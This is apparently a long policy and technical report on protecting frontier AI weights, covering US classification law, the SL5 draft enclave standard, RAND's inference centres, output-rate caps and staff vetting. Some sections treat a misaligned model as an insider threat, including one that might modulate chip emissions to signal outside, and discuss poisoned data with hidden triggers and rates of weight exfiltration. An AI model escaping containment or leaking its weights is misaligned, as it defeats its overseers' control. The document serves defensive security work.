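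Larkfield probably wouldn't get such a copy back. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the main rules on classified information, and ISOO (2026) still relied on it in its guidance about using AI with classified material. The order requires anyone who puts classified information into a new form to carry over its classification. Nobody can examine billions of weights and prove that they contain no secrets, so the government would probably treat the whole file as classified.

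The rules on intelligence gathering fit AI just as badly. Feldman (2026) explains in *The Collection Fallacy* that the rules assume information comes in separate records, which an agency can label, search and delete. Under interim guidance from November 2024, an agency that merely acquires a commercial model isn't collecting the data it was trained on. But if the agency retrains the model on data the rules cover, it must meet all the usual requirements. This may be impossible in practice, because training turns records into statistical patterns that nobody can pick out and delete.

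A commercial firm can also supply the computers for a government site. On 30 July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents chips to the biggest AI companies, said it would put its AI platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres with the contractor Leidos. Leidos will handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations, according to Constantin (2026) in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. The customers are intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, so Larkfield couldn't just rent space there for its own weights. But if the project succeeds, Larkfield will know of two firms that have run modern AI chips in a SCIF.

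None of these sites protects the copies held elsewhere. While Venado was running o3 on a classified network, OpenAI was selling access to the same model to the public from ordinary data centres. If Larkfield gave the Pentagon a copy of its best model, its own copy in Texas would be as easy to steal as before.

It might even attract more attention. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, attackers who can't get into a nuclear laboratory will look for a partner with weaker security, and every new partner gives them another way in. CSIS also warns that the government could mistake an attempt to steal commercial secrets for spying on nuclear weapons. Fear of a harsh response might deter some thieves, but such a mistake could turn an ordinary theft into an international crisis. These warnings apply mainly to partners that share data over networks, and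 less to a disk that somebody carries into an air-gapped room.

### Company sites built to SCIF standards

Larkfield can build its own enclave to protect the weights in Texas without the government's permission. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft standard for this situation, with "SL5-protected information" in place of classified information. The company's chief security officer or a site security manager approves the site, and only staff at the highest of five private vetting levels may enter the protected areas without an escort.

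The company also decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection, which gives Larkfield a lot of room to cheat. Its security chief might approve the site with one alarm still missing because the chief executive wants the next training run to start on Monday. A government official would have less reason to do this, having no product to launch. Larkfield could reduce the problem by giving an outside inspector the power to refuse approval.

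In return, Larkfield keeps control of its business. It can sell the model abroad, publish a training method or hire a French researcher without asking an agency to declassify anything, though export rules still apply.

The biggest loss is in the penalties for leaks. Government employees and contractors who disclose classified information can lose their access and their jobs, even for carelessness, and they can go to prison under the Espionage Act. An engineer who steals weights from Larkfield can also go to prison under federal trade secret law, for up to ten years, or 15 if the engineer meant to benefit a foreign government. But prosecutors have to prove that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner, so a researcher who shows off a new training method at a party has probably broken only an employment contract.

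The gap is narrower in practice. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that a trial over classified information can reveal more of it, so officials often discipline leakers internally instead of prosecuting them.

Larkfield also loses the government's vetting. Thiergart and colleagues propose that employees fill in a private version of the government's background form, which the company would check against records it can lawfully obtain. They add interviews for the most sensitive jobs. These checks would not reveal that a foreign intelligence service has been paying an applicant's brother, which an agency might know. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited" and leave open whether any company can reach SL5 without government help. As a partial remedy, they require two people to approve critical operations on the weights.

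The third loss is counterintelligence support. If a stranger at a conference offers a well-paid consulting job to an engineer at a cleared defence contractor, the contractor can ask DCSA whether it has seen that approach before. Larkfield has no such right if it isn't cleared.

Agencies could provide some of this without classifying anything. Besides the help with vetting in section 4(c), the June memorandum lets them give willing companies technical support like the support defence suppliers get. Only Congress can create new criminal penalties.

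### Can the government classify a company's weights?

Suppose officials decide that Larkfield's next model is too dangerous to leave under Larkfield's own rules and want to classify its weights as Top Secret. Under Executive Order 13526, they would have to meet four conditions.

Three of these requirements would probably be easy to meet. The person making the decision must have the authority to classify and be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. The subject must also be on the order's list, which includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security.

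The fourth condition is that the government owns or controls the information, or that the information was produced by or for the government. The order defines "information" in the same way, so it doesn't cover material with no such link to the government. Larkfield trained its model with investors' money, on rented computers, for its own customers. On an ordinary reading of the order, officials can't classify the model's weights, however dangerous the weights are.

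The answer changes when the government gets involved:

| What happens | Does the order cover the weights? |
|---|---|
| Larkfield trains a model for its own customers | No |
| The Pentagon pays Larkfield to train a model for it | Yes |
| An agency trains a copy on classified data | It covers that copy, but not Larkfield's original |
| An agency runs an unchanged copy | Unclear |
| The government buys the weights outright | Yes |

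The case is unclear because the order doesn't define "control". An agency plainly controls the copy on its own machines, and an official might argue that this is enough to classify the same weights in Texas. The argument is weak, since it would also let agencies classify any commercial software they had licensed. Larkfield should still rule it out in the contract by stating that the company made the original weights at its own expense and that any classification applies only to the government's copy.

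Ideas are harder to keep apart. If Larkfield's engineers discover something during Pentagon work that they believe needs classifying, the company has to protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The discovery could be a better training method that Larkfield was about to use in its commercial model. A company with a classified contract would be wise to keep separate teams for classified and commercial work, and to record what each team knew before the contract began.

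The order also has limits that favour companies. Officials can't classify something to restrain competition, or classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. Classification normally lasts ten years unless officials set another date, up to 25 years away. A company that lawfully holds the information can challenge its classification within the agency and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies, but the order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

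A president could rewrite the order to drop the fourth condition. This probably wouldn't be enough, because an executive order directs the government's own staff and contractors, and Larkfield may be neither. Mark and Scher find no existing authority to classify AI research. They expect courts to apply the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

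Recent policy has been more cautious than that. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review for very capable models. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the benchmarks used to decide which models qualify will be classified. The order doesn't require companies to get approval before releasing a model (Holland & Knight, 2026). The government may therefore classify the test used on Larkfield's model while the model itself remains unclassified.

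#### Nuclear information

Nuclear information follows different rules. The Atomic Energy Act covers data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the special materials they need, and using those materials to generate energy. Unless the government has declassified it, such data is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it, even a professor with no government funding. Lawyers call it "born secret", because no official has to classify it first.

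A general-purpose model might be able to produce a bomb design, even though it isn't one itself. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* says that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, and that there is a "high chance" of liability even if it pieced the answer together from public sources. That seems too confident, because the Act's criminal penalties for passing on such data depend on whether someone intended, or had reason to expect, harm to the United States or an advantage for a foreign nation. Larkfield could fairly say that it expected neither, particularly if it had tried to block such answers.

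The main precedent is also weak. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

Even on the broadest reading, the Act would give officials some control over what the model knows about nuclear weapons, but not over better ways to train models. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) lists the Act among the less promising legal tools.

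#### Secret patents

Patent law comes closer to classifying private technology. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents can order an inventor to keep an invention secret even when the government has no property interest in it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 6,471 of these orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. In fiscal year 2018, 43 of the 85 new orders were imposed on private inventors. The Federation calls this practice constitutionally suspect because it restrains private speech in advance.

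Inventors have trouble getting that objection before a court, according to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), a law student's article that calls for more warning about which inventions are at risk. Larkfield can defend itself more easily by not applying for a patent, because secrecy orders arise from patent applications. AI companies can protect their training methods as trade secrets instead, and weights are unlikely to be patented anyway.

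#### Export controls as a substitute

Export controls are a stronger tool because they apply regardless of who owns the technology. Bullock et al. rank them among the most promising existing powers, and in June 2026 the government used them against two Anthropic models. Export controls can stop Larkfield from sending controlled weights abroad or sharing them with certain foreign citizens in its San Francisco office.

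Export rules don't make the weights secret, however. One American engineer can show them to another without breaking the rules, and neither needs a clearance. The rules also do little to restrict what a model outputs. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary may be able to get controlled technical information by asking a public model for it, without access to the weights.

Lawyers disagree about the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industrial supplies to national defence. Bullock et al. consider it promising for overseeing AI, while Mark and Scher think it a risky basis for restricting models or classifying research. Both may be right, because the Act might allow the government to demand information about a large training run, but Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to keep a company's methods secret.

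For now, then, a classified development site needs either Larkfield's agreement, through a government contract or a sale, or a new law.

### Should Congress change the law?

Supporters of a new law can point to an early success of nuclear secrecy. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher cite this episode to argue that research can need as much protection as the finished weapon. A short description of a new training method could be as useful to a rival as the graphite measurement would have been to Germany.

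One proposed model for classifying AI research is the Atomic Energy Act. Congress loosened the Act in 1954 so that industry could build nuclear power stations, which suggests that a secrecy law need not end commercial use. A clear statute could also give Larkfield's enclave the penalties and government vetting it lacks.

The Constitution is a serious obstacle. The Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In September 2025, they doubted that it could show this about AI research, because the dangers were still largely predictions. Officials would need hard evidence about a particular method, rather than just a general fear of advanced AI.

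Weights would be easier to classify than training methods. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, because they are instructions to a machine and people don't read or discuss them. Training algorithms have a stronger claim to protection, because engineers write, debate and teach them. No Supreme Court decision settles either point, and courts may give commercial research less protection than academic work. If Mark and Scher are right, though, training methods would be harder than weights to keep secret by law, and they are also harder to keep inside a building.

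Secrecy would also be harder to maintain than it was in 1940, when few people could make the graphite measurement and the materials for a bomb were almost impossible to buy. Thousands of people now understand how to train language models, and many already own some of the hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the wartime secrecy at Los Alamos, where scientists lived in an unmapped town with cover stories and their children went to school behind fences. Larkfield's researchers could get jobs in London rather than accept such conditions.

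Any such law would have to work quickly. An ordinary federal rule can take eight months on top of the time needed to write it: 90 days in White House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days in final review. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that treating frontier AI as a security matter already leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say. The exemption would reduce their say further, as would keeping the rules and the research they cover secret.

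Compensation would be another source of conflict. If Congress classified Larkfield's best model, the company might quickly lose most of its customers, and its investors would demand compensation. Patent law already allows inventors to seek payment for damage caused by a secrecy order, so a law on AI would probably need a similar provision, for much larger sums.

A narrower law would avoid many of these problems. Congress could leave the weights unclassified and let companies volunteer their enclaves for government inspection. In return, agencies would vet the staff, and anyone who knowingly removed protected weights from an enclave would face criminal penalties, whatever their motive. Gekker and colleagues want some government programmes extended to unclassified work. Larkfield could leave the scheme if it proved too restrictive. The law could begin with weights, where the free-speech objection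 is weakest, and companies would still rely on contracts and trade-secret law to protect their training methods.

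## Building an enclave for weights and training clusters

If Larkfield built its own enclave in Texas, it would be aiming for much stronger security than the leading companies have today. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report, based on two unnamed people, that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Level 3 keeps out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. Progress also seems slow. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3.

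### Where ordinary standards fall short

Larkfield's landlord in Texas probably has certificates for the usual security standards. Those standards help against ordinary thieves, but they weren't written for a building that uses all its chips to train one model.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only for training. It concludes that many of the standard controls still apply. The problems are mostly inside the building, where a training cluster moves far more data between its own chips than it exchanges with the outside. Security teams normally inspect the traffic that enters and leaves, but the links between chips have no point where a firewall could inspect the data passing over them.

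Each server also has a small extra processor, called a baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart or update the machine remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system, so security software running on the server may not detect an intruder there. FAI warns that someone who takes over the network connecting these controllers could spread through the whole cluster.

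Existing standards also don't do enough to protect checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that a long training run regularly saves so that it can restart after a crash. Each checkpoint is a set of weights that someone could steal. The standards rarely deal with the faint radio signals that equipment gives off, unless the building handles classified information.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's technical security guidance, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. The draft finds no established standards or best practices specific to AI data centres. It also describes some problems with the chips, such as memory that still holds one user's data when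 the next user's job begins.

Their draft covers only the computing systems. It leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the suppliers and the staff to a separate project, so Larkfield couldn't build an enclave from it.

FAI recommends writing an "overlay", a list of additions and changes to a security catalogue that companies already use. The SL5 Task Force published one a month later, a draft standard (version 0.1) that modifies NIST's main catalogue of security controls. It is the most detailed public design for an enclave that holds training clusters, but it covers only what a company must arrange years ahead, such as buildings, chips and suppliers, so Larkfield would have to take most of the everyday controls from existing government standards.

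The draft has no official standing. Its lead author presented it at a NIST workshop in July, where a RAND speaker was also due to present a standard for level 3, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026).

### One isolated network inside another

Thiergart and colleagues start with an air-gapped network, which they call the SL5 Network. It holds research code, experimental results and less sensitive models, and has no link even to Larkfield's ordinary office systems. This protects against remote hacking, because a spy abroad who steals an engineer's password can't reach the network to use it.

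The network can span several buildings if each one meets the same security requirements, so Larkfield's researchers could work from a protected office in San Francisco and wouldn't have to move to Texas.

The Weight Enclave is a smaller network inside this one. It holds the models that the company has decided need the most protection, and every machine that reads their weights. The company trains, fine-tunes and runs those models there, and studies how their weights produce their behaviour. The second boundary is meant to protect the weights from an attacker who has already reached the outer network. Someone who controls a researcher's workstation might be able to send questions to the model, but couldn't open the file of weights.

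Larkfield needs this second boundary because new data, software and spare parts still have to cross the air gap, and any of them could carry an attack. Nevo lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the methods that state attackers use.

The Weight Enclave also helps contain the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI systems to write and run many of a company's experiments, and they treat a misaligned or hijacked model as a possible insider. The model's experiments run in confined areas of the outer network, where the code has no direct access to the weights. This version of the draft has no other measures aimed specifically at misaligned models.

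### Walls, shielding and cables

The draft requires every machine and desk with a network path to protected information to be in a "Red Zone", whose walls, floor and ceiling must follow the rules for a SCIF. It bans windows unless a safety code requires them. Each entrance must have two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, which rules out phones and video calls. The rest of the building can be a "Black Zone", with no path to the protected network.

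Unlike a reading room for paper reports, an enclave always needs TEMPEST protection, because its chips leak signals by radio and through the power line. The Red Zone therefore needs shielding and equipment that smooths its power supply.

Racks that process the protected models need a further metal enclosure that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, over a wide range of frequencies. This is partly a precaution against the model itself, because an advanced AI system might be able to vary its chips' emissions to send a message to a receiver outside. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether the racks really need this much shielding.

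A spy could tap the cable between Texas and San Francisco, so Larkfield must encrypt everything on it twice, using devices from two different manufacturers. An eavesdropper who knows about a secret flaw in one device still has to break the other.

Different manufacturers may use the same encryption algorithm, though, so one mathematical discovery could defeat both devices. That risk looks more serious now that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced that unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography. The companies see no immediate threat to the public but recommend moving faster to newer, "post-quantum" methods (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The draft requires different suppliers but not different algorithms. Larkfield should ask both suppliers which algorithms they use and when they will support the post-quantum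 standards.

Traffic that leaves the Red Zone from a Weight Enclave must also run through a hardened, alarmed conduit, even if Larkfield has encrypted it. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. A conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings but would be impractical between Texas and California. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link, however many encryption devices it has, can withstand a top state attacker.

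### Chips and signed code

In an ordinary AI server, a general-purpose computer called the host gives work to the specialised chips, or accelerators, and can usually read their memory. An attacker who takes over the host may therefore be able to copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect its data from its own host, as follows:

1. The accelerator uses a secret key from its manufacture to prove that it is genuine and started up with approved software.
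2. Encrypted data arrives, and the accelerator blocks the host from the memory it is about to use.
3. The accelerator decrypts the data and does its calculations. It encrypts anything it sends to other accelerators, in case someone has tapped the wires between them.
4. It encrypts the results before it lets the host back into that memory.

The data must be unencrypted during the calculation, so a thief with laboratory equipment could try to read it by opening the chip. The draft requires accelerators to resist and detect tampering, and suggests that they could respond by erasing sensitive data.

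Accelerators in a Weight Enclave must also block any program that lacks an approved digital signature. This stops an intruder or dishonest employee from running a small program that copies the weights. It also stops an honest researcher from inspecting the weights with a quick command, because the company has to test and sign all code before it enters the enclave. Researchers can still use the outer network to try out code that hasn't had a full review.

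Signed programs that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. One approved operation might move numbers between parts of memory, while another prepares numbers for output. A compromised host could run them in an order that sends out pieces of the weights. The chip could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, Larkfield's engineers could combine many small operations into a few large ones and check that none of these leaks data, alone or in combination. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it would complicate the engineers' work.

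### Suppliers and incoming data

A spy who alters a chip in the factory could bypass all of these protections. Larkfield therefore has to rank its suppliers by how much harm each could do, assess them continuously and put the same security terms in subcontractors' contracts. It must look for counterfeit parts and inspect important hardware, for example with X-rays. It also tests a sample of accelerators to check that the host can't read their memory and that they reject unsigned software.

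Sampling is good at finding a fault that affects every chip, but poor at finding a few altered ones. If a spy altered ten of Larkfield's 20,000 accelerators and Larkfield tested 200 at random, there would be about a 10% chance that the sample included an altered chip, and the test might still miss the alteration.

Larkfield also can't choose its suppliers freely. Only a few companies make suitable accelerators and networking equipment, and AI data centres depend on some components made in China, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank.

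Thiergart and colleagues treat data as another supply that an enemy could tamper with. A spy might plant web pages that teach a model to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase. All outside data, including text, images, test questions and software, first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it there for poisoned material and for instructions meant to hijack a model. Anything suspicious goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The company records which version of the screening software checked each item, so it can recheck items when the software improves.

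### The cap on outgoing data

Even if Larkfield gets all of these layers right, an attack that nobody had thought of could still succeed. The draft's last defence against theft is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the Weight Enclave. It works without having to recognise stolen weights or detect an intruder. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes of anything.

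Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set its own limit, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose Larkfield's model has 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and stores each one in one byte, for a total of 2 terabytes. If the outgoing link carries 10 kilobytes per second, sending the file out takes 200 million seconds, or about 6.3 years.

Text is much smaller. At about four bytes per token, the same link carries 2,500 tokens per second, or more than 200 million a day. That is plenty for a research team that mainly needs answers and experimental results.

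The table shows what happens if Larkfield chooses a different limit. The last column applies if the thief compresses the weights to an eighth of their size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Text it can carry | Time for the full weights to leave | Time if the thief compresses them eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte per second | 250 tokens per second | 63 years | 8 years |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 2,500 tokens per second | 6.3 years | 9.5 months |
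| 100 kilobytes per second | 25,000 tokens per second | 7.6 months | 29 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 250,000 tokens per second | 23 days | 3 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole link, which would block every legitimate answer, and somebody would surely notice. A thief who took only 1% of a 10-kilobyte-per-second link to stay hidden would need more than 600 years to send the uncompressed file.

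The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a company needs other controls if it doesn't hold. The assumption holds for Larkfield's research but not for its public service. If each customer reads 10 tokens per second, a 10-kilobyte-per-second link can serve only 250 customers at a time. With a link big enough for 100,000 customers, the weights could leave in less than six days.

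Larkfield can make better use of a small link. Text usually compresses more than weights do, so if Larkfield compressed its text to a quarter of the size, it could send the same 2,500 tokens per second over a 2.5-kilobyte-per-second link. Sending out the full weights over that link would take 25 years. Larkfield can also keep the model's working notes inside and send out only the final answer. The model could also write a short plan for an experiment and let a weaker model in the outer network carry it out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a more extreme design, in which the strongest model gives only very short answers to a weaker one, which writes the full text.

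Some kind of upload limit has fairly broad support. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls such limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, and Guo and Tomlinson mention them as an option for high-security sites.

Algorithmic secrets are too small for a cap to stop. A 2,000-word memo on a new training method is about 12 kilobytes and would cross Larkfield's link in just over a second. Many of these secrets never enter the Weight Enclave, because researchers discuss them and write them down on the outer network.

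The cap also doesn't apply to disks. Under the draft, any transfer too big for the link has to leave on encrypted physical media. Larkfield would need to use disks whenever it moved a finished model to another site, so it would have to guard them and their encryption keys as carefully as the link and have two people approve each transfer.

### RAND's centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a much more limited enclave. The building would be used only for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. The RAND researchers aim for Security Level 5 and believe companies can build such centres today with proven technology.

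| | SL5 draft | RAND's inference centre |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside | Training, research and inference | Inference only |
| Software | Changes often, with a signature on every program in the Weight Enclave | Fixed |
| Control on data flow | A speed limit on data leaving the Weight Enclave | One-way links between separate parts of the system |
| Hardware | Commercial accelerators, with features that some of them lack | Purpose-built, with as few features as possible |
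| Suits | A company close to automating its own AI research | National security, emergency response and pilot projects |

The one-way links are called data diodes. In a typical one, the sending end has a light source and the receiving end has only a sensor, so nothing can travel backwards, whatever the software does. An inference centre could take in questions through one diode and send out answers through another. An attacker who hid malicious code in a question could get nothing back through the incoming link, so any stolen data would have to pass the checks on outgoing answers.

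A diode that points outwards can still carry weights out, so the centre also has to control what goes through it. RAND proposes formally verified rules for messages that pass between the separate parts of the system. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design does only what its specification allows. This is practical for a small, simple device but extremely hard for a large, changing one, which is a good reason to remove every unnecessary feature. A proof can't help if the specification is wrong or if someone alters the hardware afterwards.

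*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from March, shows how engineers can arrive at a design like this. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young began with what an AI data centre must not lose, listed the steps in its work and cut as many as they could. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, few physical deliveries and hardly any staff on site. Users have to accept delays and downtime. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre brings only limited gains.

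Larkfield couldn't run its public service from such a building, and RAND accepts that the restrictions limit its use. But Larkfield could use one for a finished model it supplies to an emergency agency, which might ask a few hundred questions a day.

The proposal also partly answers a question Thiergart raised in 2025, whether inference could continue at all at Level 5. Inference probably can continue for a small group of users willing to wait. There seems to be no working example yet, though, and the RAND researchers call for detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

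### Why training is harder to enclose

An inference centre can keep the same software for months, but Larkfield's researchers change the code on their training cluster many times a week, and they often need to look inside a run that is going wrong. If every change to code in the Weight Enclave needs testing and a signature, a correction that used to take ten minutes might take a day, while thousands of expensive chips do useless work.

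The software is also much bigger. A training run relies on layers of code that the company didn't write, and signing that code doesn't protect against anything malicious that reviewers miss. In December 2022 attackers got a malicious component into PyTorch, one of the most widely used tools for building AI models. If Larkfield's reviewers had missed it, they would have signed it with the rest of the code.

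Training also requires far more outside data than inference does. A question might be a few kilobytes, and its effects usually end with the answer. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so it can affect any later answer, and the effect may appear only when a prompt contains a phrase that no tester thought to try.

Hardware in the largest AI data centres fails every day and sometimes every hour, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Each repair brings technicians and new parts into the Red Zone, and may leave Larkfield with a broken machine that once held weights. Destroying such a machine would be wiser than returning it to the manufacturer. Training has to restart from checkpoints after many of these failures, so Larkfield has to keep extra copies of the model.

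Chip failures can also hide sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson describe faulty chips that give wrong results without any error message. If a spy corrupted a small share of the calculations in a training run, Larkfield's engineers might blame a bad batch of chips.

On commercial cloud services, inference is arguably more exposed than training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in memory, points out that training usually happens on machines the developer tightly controls, while a finished model may sit for months on someone else's accelerators, where other customers' machines or someone with access to the wiring could get at the weights. That description doesn't apply to RAND's centre, which has its own building and hardware. Inference is easier to enclose if the company is willing to give up most of its customers, but there is no equally simple way to enclose training.

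### What nobody can yet buy or build

#### Chips with all the security features

Larkfield can already buy some of the protection it needs. NVIDIA sells a system that encrypts memory so that the host can't read the weights while the model is running. The system releases the model's decryption key only after checking that the right software is in place.

Commercial chips fall short of the draft in a few ways. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators relied on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose the accelerators. Commercial chipmakers also didn't promise protection against physical attacks or stop a host from combining approved operations to leak data.

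*CloakLM* adds that today's protections do little once an attacker has reached the accelerator's memory. It proposes splitting the weights and shuffling the pieces, so that a raw copy of the memory is hard to turn back into a model.

Other proposals are at an early stage. The company OPAQUE has published an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used made-up evidence in place of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). Gekker and colleagues suggest a separate device built only to guard weights. It would be simpler than an ordinary AI chip and therefore easier to verify, but it is still a research idea.

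Larkfield can't fix this with money alone. Chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design, years before the chips go on sale, and a company with 1,500 employees has little influence over what they include. Larkfield would do better to join larger buyers in asking for the same features. Chips newer than Blackwell may no longer have some of the gaps, so Larkfield should test any current chip against the draft's list before ordering it.

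#### Reliable detection of poisoned data

The draft requires companies to screen incoming data, although it describes the best available methods as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries." It says companies should fund research into better ones.

Human review won't catch what the software misses. Suppose Larkfield brings in a billion documents and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand. Twenty reviewers reading 200 documents a day each would need 250 working days to read those million harmless documents, and they still wouldn't see any poisoned document that the software had passed. Larkfield can reduce the risk by using fewer sources and recording where each document came from, but it would have to give up some useful data.

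#### Training across several sites

The biggest training runs can need more electricity than one site can supply, so companies have begun to spread them across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with its own fibre-optic cables to train one model across them in almost real time. They warn that attackers could target those connections and intercept the traffic.

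The SL5 draft doesn't allow this arrangement. Each Weight Enclave must be in one building, and Larkfield may not connect two of them directly by network. The sites' capped links are also too slow for exchanging updates. If each update were as big as the 2-terabyte model, sending one at 10 kilobytes per second would take 6.3 years.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the sites could train separately and exchange updates once a day on encrypted disks, though they call the idea speculative. The nuclear laboratories' prototype, Chandler, is a partial precedent, but the laboratories exchanged its weights by software rather than on disks. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a frontier model can be trained well with one exchange a day.

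Until someone does, the power supply at a single site limits how large a model Larkfield can train inside the enclave. Larkfield should choose a site in Texas with enough electricity for the model it expects to train after its next one, since it can't count on adding a second site later.

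## Staffing an enclave and doing research in it

No leading AI company seems to have tried the SL5 draft's working rules in full, so the draft itself is the best guide to daily work in Larkfield's enclave.

### A researcher's day

Suppose a researcher wants to know why Larkfield's newest model makes mistakes in long calculations. She can't study this from home, because Thiergart and colleagues allow access only from inside a Red Zone. She goes to the protected office in San Francisco, leaves her phone, watch and wireless headphones outside, and proves her identity in more than one way at the double doors. Two authorised people must be present in the zone at all times, so she has to wait for a colleague if she arrives first and needs someone to stay with her if she works late.

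Her computer has no internet connection. When she needs a newly published paper or a software library, somebody has to bring it in through the staging area.

She can write code on the outer network and try it on a smaller model. But her question is about the newest model, whose weights are in the Weight Enclave in Texas, and she needs to see its internal values while it runs. The draft bans interactive coding beside the weights, so she can't type a command, look at the result and type another, as she would in an ordinary lab. Each attempt has to be a complete, tested and signed program, and the results come back over the capped link.

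If she needs ten attempts at 15 minutes each, she would get her answer in an afternoon at an ordinary lab, but in two weeks if testing and signing take a working day for each attempt. The draft doesn't specify how long approval should take, so the delay would depend on how many reviewers Larkfield employs and how carefully they read.

Larkfield could save time by approving one general tool and letting researchers change its settings. It would have to limit the settings, though, because a tool that could output any information about the weights could also be used to copy them.

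The two-person rule also affects technicians. If Larkfield wants two on hand day and night, one room takes 336 hours of work a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays. At least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be a specially vetted custodian. The system can enforce joint approval by giving each person only part of a cryptographic key. Larkfield should also change the pairs regularly, so that two employees have less opportunity to plan a theft together.

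### Experiments on the outer network

Work on the outer network is much freer because code there doesn't need a full review. A protected model could design an experiment, have it run there on a confined machine, and fix and retry a failed program without anyone signing each version.

The researcher who waits two weeks to look inside the newest model could therefore run hundreds of experiments on small models overnight. Larkfield should use small models where it can and keep the signed programs for questions that require the big model. This won't always work, because large models can have abilities and faults that small ones lack.

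### The five staff tiers

Under the draft, every job gets one of five "sensitivity levels", from ordinary office work at level 1 to looking after the weights at level 5. Each level carries all the obligations of the level below, plus more of its own.

| Level | What the employee accepts | How the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring | A background form, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
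| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs | The same form, with closer monitoring |
| 4 | Giving notice of travel, and two-person approval of sensitive operations | Interviews with the employee and with referees |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems |

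The company repeats the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. It also repeats them when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring turns up a warning sign.

The descriptions suggest that only a small group of custodians would be at level 5, but the entry rule would make that difficult. The outer network is entirely inside Red Zones, where anyone below level 5 needs a level 5 escort the whole time and a log of everything they do. If Larkfield had 200 researchers and only 20 were at level 5, each of the 20 would have to escort nine colleagues and would get no research done. Larkfield would have to bring nearly all of its researchers to level 5, or depart from the draft by relaxing the rule in offices with no direct access to weights.

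### What private vetting can't find

A private investigator can confirm a degree, call former managers and search court records. Government investigators can also check an applicant against the files of the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Lying to them on the official form is a crime, but an applicant who lied on Larkfield's private copy would usually lose only the job.

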